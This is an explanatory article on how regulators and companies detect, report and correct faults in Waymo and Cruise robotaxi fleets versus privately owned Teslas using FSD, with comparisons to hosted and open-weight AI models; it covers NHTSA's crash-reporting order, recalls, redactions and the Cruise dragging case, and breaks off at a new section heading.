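# Centrally operated fleets and individually owned autonomous systems: which are easier to oversee and correct?

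## What are the four arrangements, and who controls each?

Autonomous systems are machines and programs that carry out a task with little or no moment-to-moment human direction. They reach the public in two main ways. In a centrally operated fleet, a company runs many units of one system and keeps the power to observe, restrict and update each of them. Individually owned systems are units that private people buy and use themselves, whether or not the maker keeps a connection to them. The difference matters when something goes wrong, because someone has to notice the fault and someone has to be able to change or stop the system. These may be different people with different interests.

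The contrast is most concrete in cars. Robotaxi companies run fleets of driverless vehicles, while carmakers sell driving software to private owners, and US regulators publish records of the defects in both. Similarly, some AI models run only on computers that their developer controls, while others are files that anyone can download and run.

### A robotaxi and a private car

Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in 15 US cities, as Paoletto (2026) reported in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*. Passengers order rides through an app. Waymo's software drives the cars, and Waymo staff can assist a car remotely in difficult situations.

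The private car is a Tesla whose owner has paid for Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD. This software also steers, brakes and accelerates, on city streets as well as highways. But in its subscription agreement, Tesla requires the driver to watch the road and keep their hands on the wheel, and states that FSD "does not make the vehicle autonomous". The driver is responsible for operating the car safely, and for any speeding fines, even while the software is driving.

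Engineers describe this difference with J3016, a scale from 0 to 5 published by the standards body SAE International. It divides driving into parts, including controlling the car's direction and speed, and "object and event detection and response", which means watching the surroundings, recognising what is there and reacting to it. At Level 2, which SAE calls partial driving automation and carmakers and regulators commonly call driver assistance, the software controls both steering and speed, while a human supervises and completes the watching and reacting. From Level 3 upwards, the software, which SAE calls an automated driving system (ADS), does all the driving within set limits on roads, places, weather and speed. At Level 3, a person must still take over when the system signals. At Level 4, which includes Waymo's cars, the system must be able to reach a safe stop without a person taking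 over.

The level records who has which duty and is a poor guide to how well the software drives. FSD could improve a great deal and remain at Level 2 as long as Tesla left the supervising to the driver. NHTSA, the US vehicle safety regulator, classes FSD accordingly. Its letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), calls FSD a "partial automation system" and takes its definitions of the driving task from J3016.

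Both kinds of car receive over-the-air updates, which are software changes delivered by mobile network or Wi-Fi without a workshop visit. These can change how a car behaves long after it is sold. When Tesla began moving from cameras and radar to cameras alone in 2021, it wrote software to detect when the cameras' view was impaired and sent it to both new cars and those already on the road.

Tesla sells cars to individual owners, but it also runs a robotaxi service in Austin, Texas. *特斯拉第三季度净利润下滑43%，马斯克谈FSD入华进展* (刘, 2026), a Chinese newspaper's account of Tesla's quarterly results, reports that the service's cars had covered nearly 2 million miles without a human supervisor by the end of September 2026. For questions of control, those cars belong with Waymo's.

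### How many cars there are

Waymo's recall filings indicate the size of its fleet. In November 2026 the company filed two recalls on one day, each covering 4,488 vehicles, which Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, took to be the entire US fleet. That number is consistent with earlier growth. Waymo had confirmed passing 2,000 vehicles in September 2025, and a recall in spring 2026 covered 3,791, as reported in The Next Web's *Waymo recalls 3,791 robotaxis after a vehicle drove into a flooded road* (2026). Waymo intends to have 20,000 by the end of 2027, according to DiMauro (2026), in *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*.

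The Tesla population is some 700 times larger, and its size is known much less exactly. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the document with which NHTSA widened an investigation in March 2026, estimates that 3,203,754 US Teslas are "equipped with FSD". This is not the number of people who use it. In its July letter, NHTSA defined the cars under investigation as all those that had ever had FSD activated in the United States, and asked Tesla which of them had an active subscription on 1 June. Tesla counted 1.74 million active FSD customers at the end of September, as 刘 reported. This includes people who bought the software outright and people who pay monthly, but not free trials. The count is worldwide, so the number of active American customers must be lower, perhaps well under half the number of equipped cars.

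### NHTSA, recalls and state permits

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), part of the US Department of Transportation, investigates vehicle defects and oversees recalls. Makers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards and do not need NHTSA's approval to sell them, but the agency can examine their reasoning after certification. It began examining Tesla's reasoning for the Cybercab in September 2026. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) records that the car lacks a conventional steering wheel and pedals, so a private person could own one but not drive it.

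A recall is a maker's formal declaration that its product has a safety defect, together with a free remedy. It need not bring any car back to a workshop. US law counts faults in a vehicle's performance as defects, along with faults in its parts and materials, so code that steers a car into a construction zone qualifies, as does a cracked brake line. The danger creates the duty to recall, whether the remedy is a new part or a new program. An update that only adds a feature needs no recall.

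Waymo's filings show how far recalls have moved from repairing cars in a workshop. In May 2025 the company recalled 1,212 units of driving software older than the version it had released six months earlier, on 7 November 2024, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025). In June 2026 it recalled 3,871 driving systems, and NHTSA (2026) listed the faulty component as self-driving software. Waymo reported that 100% of those systems had the defect, whereas a badly made part may be flawed in only a few of the cars a recall covers.

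When the maker can simply send the update, the declaration mainly adds a public record that describes the fault, gives the number of affected units, and states a remedy that NHTSA can hold the company to.

Makers usually file recalls themselves, but NHTSA can press them to do so. Its investigators begin with a preliminary evaluation and may upgrade it to an engineering analysis, which the agency must carry out before it can seek a recall, as explained in KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes*. NHTSA upgraded its investigation of Tesla's FSD in March 2026, about 17 months after opening it. If the agency finds a safety defect and Tesla still declines to act, a panel will consider whether to force a recall, according to Marquette (2026), in *NHTSA expands probe of Tesla's 'full self-driving' mode*.

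Broadly, the federal government regulates the vehicle and the states regulate who may drive on their roads. The human driver of a private Tesla needs an ordinary licence. A driverless car has no human driver, so California issues permits to the company that runs it and can later restrict what they allow. From 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety" after several of them had driven into active construction zones. The order applied only to Waymo and only to freeways, and the department did not have to wait for NHTSA to find a defect.

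### A hosted chatbot and a downloaded model

ChatGPT is a hosted model, which means it runs on computers that its developer, OpenAI, controls or rents from a cloud company. People send requests through an app or a programming interface (API) and get answers back, but the model itself stays on those computers. If OpenAI replaces the model overnight, every user has the new version the next morning, whether or not they want it.

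OpenAI has also released open-weight models, including gpt-oss-20b in August 2025. A model's weights are the numbers, set by training, that determine how it responds, and the developer of an open-weight model publishes them as a file. Anyone can download gpt-oss-20b, run it on a good laptop without an internet connection, train it further on material they choose, and share the altered version, all of which the licence allows. OpenAI can publish an improved model, but the copies already on other people's machines stay as they are until their holders replace them.

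A business can also download open weights and serve the model to its own customers. The business then operates a hosted model, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, although it did not train the model and cannot control anyone else's copies.

### Four questions that "ownership" blurs

In its report on the June recall, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo said it could identify the affected cars because it had information about the software on each one, and that it had this information because it "owns all potentially affected vehicles". But the information comes from running the cars and maintaining their software, not from owning them. A car rental company may not know which software version its own cars carry, while a robotaxi company that leased every vehicle from a bank could still know this. Ownership does have one practical effect, which is that Waymo has no outside owners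 to notify.

It helps to ask separately who holds legal title to the unit, who operates it from day to day, who can change its software, and who can switch it off.

| | Waymo robotaxi | Private Tesla with FSD | Hosted chatbot | Downloaded open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds title? | Waymo | The buyer, or a lender or leasing company | The developer, though a cloud company may own the computers | The user owns the computer and has a licensed copy of the weights |
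| Who operates it? | Waymo | The driver | The developer runs it; the user sets it tasks | The user |
| Who can change its software? | Waymo | Tesla | The developer | The user, on that copy only |
| Who can switch it off? | Waymo | The driver, at any moment; Tesla, by suspending a subscription | The developer, for everyone | The user, on that copy only |

The company that runs a robotaxi or chatbot controls nearly every aspect of it, while the user controls nearly every aspect of a downloaded model. Control of a private Tesla is split between the buyer, who owns the car and must supervise it, and Tesla, which keeps control of the code. Tesla's agreement also lets it suspend or cancel a subscription for unauthorised or inappropriate use, or when payments stop.

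In who owns and operates them, a robotaxi is roughly like a hosted model, and a private Tesla is roughly like a downloaded one. The comparison fails on who can change the software, because Tesla can still send updates to a privately owned car, while a downloaded model has no update channel to its maker. If that channel matters more for safety than ownership does, a private Tesla may have more in common with ChatGPT than with gpt-oss-20b.

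It is less certain how useful the channel is in practice. After a fatal FSD crash in November 2023, which is part of NHTSA's investigation, Tesla developed an update to the software that detects poor visibility. In March 2026, NHTSA still had no information on when Tesla had sent out the update or which cars had it, though Tesla may well have known. Without knowing which version a car is running, NHTSA will have trouble judging whether the fix works.

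The table doesn't list governments because none of them can turn these systems off directly. California could take Waymo's driverless cars off its freeways quickly because it had to instruct only one company, which could instruct every car. An order to stop using a downloaded model would have to reach everyone who has a copy.

### Six steps of correction

Correcting a faulty system takes six steps: detect, report, decide, restrict, repair and verify. Waymo's June 2026 recall included all six, though not in that order.

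Detecting a fault means noticing that the system is misbehaving. On 11 and 19 April, Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones, six times in all, and on 20 April an internal safety committee began reviewing these events. Restricting means limiting what the system may do while the fault remains. The committee restricted freeway driving until the company had made some operational changes. On 18 May seven more cars drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area, and the next day the committee restricted freeway driving again.

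Deciding means concluding that the fault calls for formal action, which Waymo's Safety Board did on 8 June. Reporting means telling those outside the company who have a right to know. The notice to NHTSA is dated 12 June, two months after the first event. Repairing means changing the system so that the fault no longer occurs. Waymo began installing new software on 16 June, and by 29 June every car capable of driverless operation had it.

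Whether Waymo finishes a repair before filing a recall varies with the fault. When it recalled its cars for driving into flooded roads, it tightened their weather limits and updated their maps as an interim remedy, to lower the risk until the final repair was ready. NHTSA (2026) recorded that all affected cars had this update by 20 April, ten days before Waymo filed the recall. One of the November recalls concerned cars that failed to stay stopped when police signalled by hand, and Waymo had finished that repair before filing.

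Verifying a repair means checking that it reached every unit and fixed the fault. This can take months of ordinary driving. Rivers reported that Waymo's cars had eight incidents in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November 2026, and three more on 9 November.

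## Who notices when a car's driving software misbehaves?

When a Waymo car drives into a closed lane, nobody is behind the wheel to notice, so Waymo has to learn of the mistake from the car's data, its own staff, a passenger or somebody in the street. A private Tesla has a driver who is responsible for noticing mistakes, but that driver watches only one car and has little reason to report a mistake they corrected in time.

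### What a robotaxi operator can see

Operators rely first on telemetry, the data a system sends back about its state and behaviour. When a Waymo car's software detects a possible collision, it alerts the company's staff at once, according to Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026), a filing to California's utilities commission that sets out the company's passenger safety plan. Staff can then look through the car's cameras, ask the riders whether anyone is hurt and call the emergency services. After a Waymo car hit a student in Santa Monica, a Waymo agent in Michigan called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb, according to investigators from the US National Transportation Safety Board.

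Waymo's remote assistance agents respond to requests from the cars rather than watching them drive. They might check whether a cabin is clean or suggest a path around an obstacle. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 agents are on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000, or about one for every 43 cars. An exchange typically lasts seconds, and then the agent takes a request from another car.

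An agent therefore sees a scene mainly when the software has low confidence in its interpretation. If the software misreads a scene with high confidence, it may not send a request, and nobody will be watching as the car continues.

These exchanges leave records. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, told US Senator Edward Markey that Aurora, which runs driverless lorries, records each session from the moment a specialist opens the software. Waymo told Markey in its own letter that it logs every interaction between an agent and a car. After a crash, its most senior agents also gather photographs, police reports and sensor logs. All seven companies that Markey questioned refused to disclose how often their staff step in, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators*, so outsiders cannot judge how much of the driving remote staff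 see.

Passengers can also report bad driving to Waymo's Rider Support from a screen in the car. Waymo creates a case record for every contact, sorts the records by subject and watches for trends. A complaint about dangerous driving enters the same system as a question about a promotion, so whether Waymo notices the problem depends heavily on how the support agent files the complaint. Passengers also can't report what a car does when it travels empty between rides.

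Fleet cars return to depots, where mechanics and service staff prepare them for the next passengers. A technician checks that each car is ready before switching it to driverless mode, according to Let's Talk Self-Driving, a public-education site. This inspection can reveal a dirty sensor or a damaged bumper, but it is unlikely to reveal that the software misinterpreted a row of cones the night before.

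The logs become much more useful once somebody knows what to look for. Because one company holds the records of every car, its engineers can in principle search the whole fleet for events similar to one described in a single complaint. Waymo, for example, keeps fleet-wide data on cars that stop on the road. In January 2026 it asserted that these data were confidential, then chose to disclose them to the utilities commission.

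### What Tesla learns from private cars

Private Teslas send telemetry too, but less of it arrives. NHTSA investigated Autopilot, Tesla's older driver assistance system, which combines cruise control with automatic steering. When the agency closed the case, it concluded in *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (April 2024) that Tesla "is not aware of every crash involving Autopilot even for severe crashes".

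Tesla generally learns of a crash automatically only if the car fires one of the small explosive charges that inflate the airbags, tighten the seat belts or raise the bonnet to protect a pedestrian. The antenna also has to survive the impact, and the car has to be within mobile coverage. NHTSA calculated that airbags inflate in only 18% of police-reported crashes. This is a rough guide to what Tesla misses, since the figure covers cars of every make and a seat belt can tighten without an airbag inflating. Drivers also never report many minor crashes to the police, and those are the least likely to set off a charge.

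Such a trigger can miss crashes like those involving Smart Summon, which lets owners call a parked Tesla over by phone. NHTSA identified 97 crashes during Summon sessions. Almost all involved claims for minor damage, and the agency knew of none in which an airbag had inflated, the news site Electrek reported when the agency closed its investigation in April 2026.

Even so, Tesla probably hears of more crashes than most carmakers do. When NHTSA asked other makers of Level 2 systems how they learned of crashes, a majority said they relied mainly on customers filing claims afterwards. A maker can learn a good deal about privately owned cars if it builds a data link into them.

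A company that receives crash data may not produce it later. In 2019 a Tesla on Autopilot struck a young couple in Florida, killing one of them. Thadani and Siddiqui reported in *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash* that the company told the plaintiffs it lacked crucial data about the crash. A hacker working for the plaintiffs then recovered the data from a chip in the car, and Tesla later said in court that it had held the data on its own servers all along. An engineer for the plaintiffs testified that Tesla had received the data within minutes of the crash and that the car had then "unlinked" its own copy (quoted in Electrek, 2025).

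That dispute concerned a single known crash. Finding every crash of one kind among millions of cars is harder. During NHTSA's investigation of FSD in poor visibility, Tesla told the agency that limits in its internal data and labelling had prevented it from consistently identifying crashes with FSD engaged. Tesla could therefore have had a record of a crash without counting it as an FSD crash. NHTSA concluded in March 2026 that these limits could have led to under-reporting during parts of the period under investigation.

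The same investigation provides rare evidence of how long information can take to reach engineers. Tesla reported the fatal crash of November 2023 to NHTSA on 27 June 2024 and began developing its update the next day. NHTSA did not state when Tesla first learned of the crash, so the seven months may include delays in transmitting data, reviewing it or making a decision.

Faults that cause no crash are even harder for an airbag trigger to catch. In December 2025 NHTSA was investigating whether FSD ran red lights and entered opposing lanes. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) listed 62 complaints, 4 media reports and 14 reports under the federal crash-reporting order as evidence. Tesla may have known of many more such events, and in the same letter NHTSA asked the company for the complaints and field reports it held. But most of the evidence NHTSA had by then came from people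 outside the company.

### The driver as monitor

The driver is best placed to catch a missed red light. NHTSA's Autopilot investigation gives some idea of how drivers fail to catch such errors. For 109 crashes in which the front of a Tesla hit something in its path, investigators worked out how long an attentive driver could have seen the hazard. It was visible for at least five seconds in 59 crashes, including 19 in which it was visible for ten seconds or more. In 135 crashes with data on the driver's reaction, 82% of the drivers braked less than a second before impact or not at all. NHTSA noted that drivers crashed this way despite meeting Tesla's criteria for staying engaged.

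These figures come only from crashes, so they do not show how often drivers fail. When a driver brakes for a red light that FSD has missed, the crash is prevented, so there is no airbag deployment, insurance claim or police report. Tesla's computers may record that the driver took over, but braking alone does not show why, since drivers also take over for other reasons, such as changing their mind about where to turn. NHTSA learns nothing unless the driver complains or the agency asks Tesla for the data. It therefore receives less evidence of the faults that drivers catch most reliably.

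A system's design also affects how well people supervise it. When drivers tried to adjust Autopilot's steering, the wheel resisted and the automatic steering then switched off, whereas other makers' systems paused and resumed. NHTSA thought Tesla's design could discourage drivers from taking part in the driving. It also found 55 crashes in which the driver appeared to have accidentally switched off the automatic steering while the cruise control stayed on. In 43 of these, the crash came less than five seconds later.

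That interval affects which crashes are counted. Tesla counts a crash as involving FSD only if the software was active at impact or within the five seconds before, according to a letter from Senator Edward J. Markey's office. A rule like this could exclude the other 12 of the 55 Autopilot crashes. In its July 2026 letter on poor visibility, NHTSA asked about crashes in which FSD was engaged at any time in the last 15 seconds.

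Drivers also need to know when the software may not be working properly. In 2024 Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert, which warns of poor visibility, from red to yellow and removed its chime. NHTSA has asked Tesla why it made the changes and whether it tested their effect on drivers. The agency wrote that drivers in the nine crashes under investigation may not have known that conditions had impaired FSD, or that they were responsible for stepping in. It also asked about Elon Musk's reply on X to a user who wondered whether he could text while FSD was driving. Musk, Tesla's chief executive, had answered, "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes".

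Carmakers can also monitor the driver. A sensor in the steering wheel can detect the force of a hand, but a camera facing the driver lets software estimate where the driver is looking and sound a warning when they look away from the road. Monitoring can also provide evidence after a crash. For each crash in the red-light investigation, NHTSA asked Tesla for a timeline starting 30 seconds before the first violation, including how the software had classified the driver's attention, whether it had detected hands on the wheel, and what warnings it gave. Such a timeline can help an investigator distinguish a driver who looked away from one who was watching and got no useful warning.

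A driver-monitoring camera is of limited help in detecting software errors. It can catch a driver neglecting the road, but it does not check the driving software for errors, and a driver whose eyes are on the road may be thinking about something else.

### Events that nobody labels as faults

Robotaxi operators hold more detailed records than Tesla has of its customers' cars, but an operator can have a record of an error without noticing it. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus that was picking up children. The car's software sent a query to remote assistance about whether the bus had active signals, according to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). An agent in Michigan answered "No", although the bus had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out, and the car then drove past.

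Waymo's log of this exchange would presumably show a question, an answer, and the car moving off without hitting anything. The log would look much the same if the agent had been right. The car had no rider to complain, and the drivers of five other vehicles also passed the bus. The Austin school district, whose buses carry cameras, reported this incident and others like it.

Automatic checks can easily measure an impact, but they have trouble with illegal passes of school buses, which can look like smooth, ordinary driving. If the software could reliably tell that a bus was loading children, the car would probably have waited. Newer software or a person with time to study the video could catch the mistake, but something first has to pick out that clip from the four million miles that Waymo's cars drive every week.

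NHTSA's investigation of Waymo and school buses, opened in October 2025, began with a media report about a car in Atlanta. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* lists only that incident and no reports from Waymo. The company may well have known about the incident already, since the list covers only what had reached the agency. But NHTSA first heard about the problem from an outsider, as it did with many of the FSD violations.

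Waymo can act fast once it recognises a pattern, as it did with the construction zones in Phoenix. The fleet's advantage seems to come mostly once staff know what to look for and can pull the video and check every other car for the same problem. A watchful bus driver may be as useful as a large database for noticing a new kind of mistake.

### What constant recording costs in privacy

More recording would close some of these gaps, but it would reduce the privacy of the people recorded. Waymo uses cameras inside its cars to check that they are clean, find lost items, help in emergencies, see whether riders follow the rules and improve its products. Cameras on the outside also film pedestrians, who have not agreed to terms of service.

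Privacy depends as much on who can view the camera footage as on what the cameras record. About half of Waymo's remote assistance agents work in the Philippines, and the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey objected that foreign laws may apply there instead of US data-protection rules. Zoox, another robotaxi company, told Markey in a letter that its remote staff have no access to riders' personal information and are not allowed to take sensitive material out of the operations centre.

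Tesla described a stricter rule for its robotaxis in its reply to the senator. It stores vehicle data in encrypted or de-identified form and allows access only if there is a safety-critical event, the user consents or the law requires it. This protects passengers' privacy, but taken literally, the rule could stop engineers from finding a fault that nobody has yet classed as safety-critical.

Private owners have the camera that checks their attention in their own cars, and an investigation can expose their identity and location as well as their driving. In the red-light case, NHTSA asked Tesla for the owner's name, telephone number, email and street address for each reported incident, along with the time and coordinates. Investigators need details like these to match a complaint to a car's logs, but the details also show where a particular person was at a particular minute.

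## What must be reported to the authorities, and what can the public see?

NHTSA learns of many crashes because it orders companies to report them. It first issued its Standing General Order in June 2021, to named companies that make or operate cars with automated driving or driver assistance. The current version, *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025 and runs until April 2028. A company that reports late, incompletely or falsely risks a civil penalty of up to $27,874 a day per violation, and up to about $139 million for a related series of violations.

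In May 2026, NHTSA considered public comments and left the order unchanged. The order named 106 companies by then. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) also mentions a plan to make the order a permanent regulation. The order places no duty on private owners, so the driver of a crashed Tesla doesn't have to tell NHTSA anything, but Tesla must report a serious crash if it knows of one.

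### Which crashes count

A crash falls under the order if the system was engaged at any time in the 30 seconds before it began. This includes some crashes that Tesla's five-second rule leaves out because the driver took over or the software disengaged more than five seconds beforehand. A crash counts even if the automated car touched nothing, as long as its braking or steering contributed, or is alleged to have contributed, to another vehicle's collision.

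The company's next obligations depend on the harm and the level of automation. All deadlines are counted from the day the company receives notice.

| Most serious result of the crash | ADS, such as a Waymo robotaxi | Level 2, such as a private Tesla using FSD |
|---|---|---|
| A death, a trip to hospital for treatment, an airbag deployment, or a blow to a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist | Report within five days | Report within five days |
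| A vehicle towed away | Report within five days | No report |
| Property damage likely to exceed $1,000 | Report by the 15th of the next month | No report |
| Less damage, but the automated car hit another vehicle or object, or was the only vehicle involved | Report by the 15th of the next month | No report |
| Less damage, after another vehicle hit the automated car | No report | No report |

Suppose that on 3 March a car pulls away from the kerb at walking pace and scrapes a parked van. The scrape causes $600 of damage, nobody is hurt, no airbag inflates and the van can still be driven. If the car is a Waymo robotaxi and Waymo learns of the scrape that day, Waymo must report it by 15 April because its car struck another vehicle. If the car is a private Tesla using FSD, Tesla doesn't have to report the scrape, even if it has a complete record of it.

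If the van needs a tow truck, Waymo's deadline shortens to five days, while Tesla still doesn't have to report. The two companies face the same deadline only if the result is worse, for example if someone in the van goes to hospital.

The gap was narrower in 2021, when the order also covered Level 2 crashes in which a vehicle was towed (NHTSA, 2021). The 2025 amendment dropped those crashes and abolished a one-day deadline for reporting the most serious crashes. Consumer Reports, a US consumer organisation, welcomed the decision to keep the order but objected that the new version left out some reporting and did little about companies that under-report.

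NHTSA says it applies stricter rules to an ADS because an ADS does all the driving itself. The rules don't depend on who owns the car or whether it charges fares. A privately owned car with an ADS would come under the stricter rules, while a company's fleet of Level 2 cars would come under the lighter ones.

Neither set of rules covers a mistake that doesn't lead to a collision. The order doesn't require a report when a Waymo car passes a loading school bus or a Tesla runs a red light without a collision. Some commenters wanted NHTSA to collect reports of near misses, but the agency declined because of the extra work for companies. It relies instead on complaints, news reports and its own investigations to learn about them.

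### Why the totals cannot rank the two arrangements

NHTSA expects to receive reports of about 5,425 ADS crashes and 3,704 Level 2 crashes in an average year. These totals are a poor way to compare safety because the reporting rules differ. The ADS total is higher even though there are far more private Teslas than robotaxis, but nearly half of it (2,615) consists of monthly reports of minor damage, which makers of Level 2 systems don't have to file. The other 2,810 include crashes that count only because a vehicle was towed.

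Comparing only crashes in which an airbag inflated would avoid the problem of different thresholds. But the order doesn't require companies to state how many miles their systems drove, so nobody can calculate crash rates without finding mileage elsewhere. Even with mileage, a robotaxi that spends its day in city traffic would need to be compared with private cars on similar streets. NHTSA calls the order an early-warning mechanism and acknowledges that it did not design the order for "apples-to-apples" comparisons. The agency can ask companies for mileage if it needs it for an investigation.

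The counts also depend on which crashes each company learns about. NHTSA defines notice broadly, so a news story, a customer's complaint or a lawsuit counts as well as a signal from the car, even if the company has not verified the allegation. But a maker cannot report a crash it doesn't know about. Robotaxi operators seldom have this problem, and NHTSA assumes that they normally monitor all their crashes. It also expects companies to send new information later for 9% of Level 2 crashes, compared with 4% of the ADS crashes reported within five days. That would be consistent with makers of private cars starting with less complete information.

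In *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*, Lambert (2026) counted nearly 4,000 Tesla crashes and found that Tesla files about 85% of all Level 2 reports. Lambert thinks Tesla's systems have probably driven more miles than any rival's, so the number alone does not show that they are worse. Through its data link, Tesla also learns of crashes that other makers would miss. A carmaker that removed such a link would probably file fewer reports the next year, even if its cars were no safer.

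Under earlier versions of the order, companies sometimes classed a Level 2 system as an ADS or an ADS as Level 2, so the division between the two categories has been unreliable. NHTSA has been working with the companies to correct the records.

### Tesla's late reports

The deadlines start when a company learns of a crash, so NHTSA can enforce them only if it can establish when that was. NHTSA (2025) identified numerous Tesla reports that had arrived several months or more after the crashes they described. Tesla had to report most of these crashes within one or five days of learning of them. It had filed many of the reports in a single batch and others on a rolling basis. Tesla blamed the delays on a problem with its data collection, which it said it had fixed.

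On 19 August 2025 NHTSA opened an audit query, AQ25002, to find out why the reports were late and whether others were still missing. Its *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), sent to Tesla in September, listed more than 120 reports and asked when Tesla had first received notice of each crash. The agency had also received allegations of crashes that Tesla might never have reported, even though customers had described them in claims to the company.

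NHTSA's questions in a revised letter sent on 10 October give some idea of how Tesla learned of the older crashes. The sources Tesla had listed on the forms included an "Internal Data Process Review", a data privacy request, a verbal notification from an employee, and the National Transportation Safety Board. NHTSA asked for a history of outages in Tesla's databases and telemetry, and for details of car components that may have failed to transmit. The delay could therefore have arisen at several points, in the car or at Tesla, before anyone decided whether to report.

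In the October letter, NHTSA also asked why Tesla had not reported a crash that killed four people, which the *Independent*, a British newspaper, had covered that September. Tesla had blamed a drunk driver. NHTSA wanted to know what Tesla does when a complaint or lawsuit alleges something that Tesla's own data do not support. The order is strict about such allegations when they concern the crash or its consequences. It is less explicit about allegations that the software was engaged, which may be the point in dispute in a crash with a drunk driver.

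Tesla sent an initial response on 21 November 2025. In Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025), a company lawyer asked NHTSA to keep the marked parts secret "in perpetuity", arguing that they would show competitors how Tesla's cars transmit data and how it investigates incidents. The audit query was still running in March 2026, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*.

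Nothing published so far proves that Tesla deliberately delayed the reports, and a broken data pipeline would explain a late batch well. But even an accidental fault matters a lot for private cars, because NHTSA's reports on all of a maker's cars depend on that maker's systems.

### What companies black out

NHTSA publishes the crash reports on its website and updates them monthly. Companies may claim confidentiality for three items: the software version, whether the car was within its operating conditions, and the written narrative of the crash. NHTSA instructs them to keep these claims narrow and to put brackets around the specific words they want to protect. The agency still receives the full text.

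Waymo publishes its crash narratives, which often run to more than 200 words and describe individual manoeuvres, according to Torque News. Tesla has redacted the narrative in 99.9% of its Level 2 reports, Lambert found, while GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota redact almost none of theirs. Those four companies also sell cars to private owners, so the redaction is Tesla's practice rather than a consequence of private ownership.

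Lambert has been trying to identify the crashes in the redacted reports by matching the details that are still public (city, month, road, vehicle and time) with local news. *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) applies this method to a crash in New Jersey on 22 August 2026. A Tesla crossed a grass median, hit a tree and then struck an oncoming car, killing its driver, Phillip Eastman. The police said the Tesla's driver had lost control, and no news report mentioned driver assistance, but Tesla's report to NHTSA listed the system as "Verified Engaged".

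That entry doesn't show that the software caused the crash, or even that it was steering when the car left the road, because "engaged" covers any use in the 30 seconds before impact. The narrative might settle the question, but the public cannot read it.

Tesla at first treated its own robotaxis the same way. In February, Fortune (2026) described it as the only robotaxi company that hid the details of all its crashes. In May, Tesla refiled its reports with the narratives visible, according to Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes*. The crashes happened in Austin between July 2025 and March 2026, each with a Tesla safety monitor in the car.

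According to the narratives, the robotaxi was standing still in six of the 17 crashes when something hit it, such as a city bus or a pedicab. In two others, a remote operator had taken over from the software and drove the car into a metal fence at 8 mph in one case and a construction barricade at 9 mph in the other. Without the narratives, an outsider could easily have blamed the software for these two crashes. The human backup was at fault, which a robotaxi company would want to fix quite differently from a software error.

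When the *Washington Post* sued NHTSA for crash records, Tesla argued for secrecy because rivals could use the records to "assess the efficacy" of its hardware and software, The Drive reported. A federal judge largely agreed, according to Mealey's *Partial Judgment Granted To Tesla In FOIA Dispute Over Vehicle Safety Records* (2026). The judge found that the narratives and version data were confidential because disclosing them would cause competitive harm, but was not persuaded that this was true of data on operating conditions.

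The ruling lets Tesla keep its narratives secret, though its competitors Waymo and Zoox publish theirs. For now, the public can read how a pedicab clipped the mirror of a stopped Tesla robotaxi, but not Tesla's account of the crash that killed Eastman.

### What Cruise left out

A published narrative is still the company's own account. Cruise, a robotaxi company controlled by General Motors, gave regulators a seriously incomplete account of a crash in San Francisco on the night of 2 October 2023.

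A human driver in another car hit a woman crossing the street and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked, ran over her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car pulled over towards the kerb, as programmed. The woman was trapped underneath, and the car dragged her about 20 feet, reaching roughly 7 mph. She survived with severe injuries.

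Cruise had the car's video within hours. The next day its staff met officials from several agencies, including NHTSA and California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). The DMV later said that Cruise had shown it a video that ended when the car first stopped. Cruise maintained that it had played the whole recording.

Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, published its findings in January 2024. It concluded that staff had tried to show the full video but that poor internet connections had disrupted some of the viewings. Nobody from Cruise mentioned to the officials that the car had dragged the woman, although more than 100 employees already knew. According to the law firm, Cruise's leaders were preoccupied with correcting news reports that blamed their car for the first impact. Cruise also left the dragging out of its early written reports to NHTSA under the Standing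 General Order.

The DMV learned of the second movement from another government agency and received the full video on 13 October. On 24 October it suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars, citing the danger to the public and the company's misrepresentation of safety information. Cruise stopped its driverless service across the United States two days later, and in November it recalled 950 cars to change how the software responds after a collision.

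The penalties took another year. California's Public Utilities Commission, which licenses passenger services, fined Cruise $112,500 in June 2024. In September Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million over the incomplete crash reports. In November Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation, and agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on it.

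The fines add up to about $2.1 million, which is trivial compared with what the company had cost. Losing the permits did far more damage, and the DMV could take them away only because it eventually saw the rest of the video. Cruise had collected the kind of evidence that makes a fleet easy to investigate, and its staff understood it, but for some days regulators still lacked a clear account of the most important fact about the crash. Complete telemetry helps a regulator only if the company hands it over or someone else can reveal what is missing.

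### What California adds

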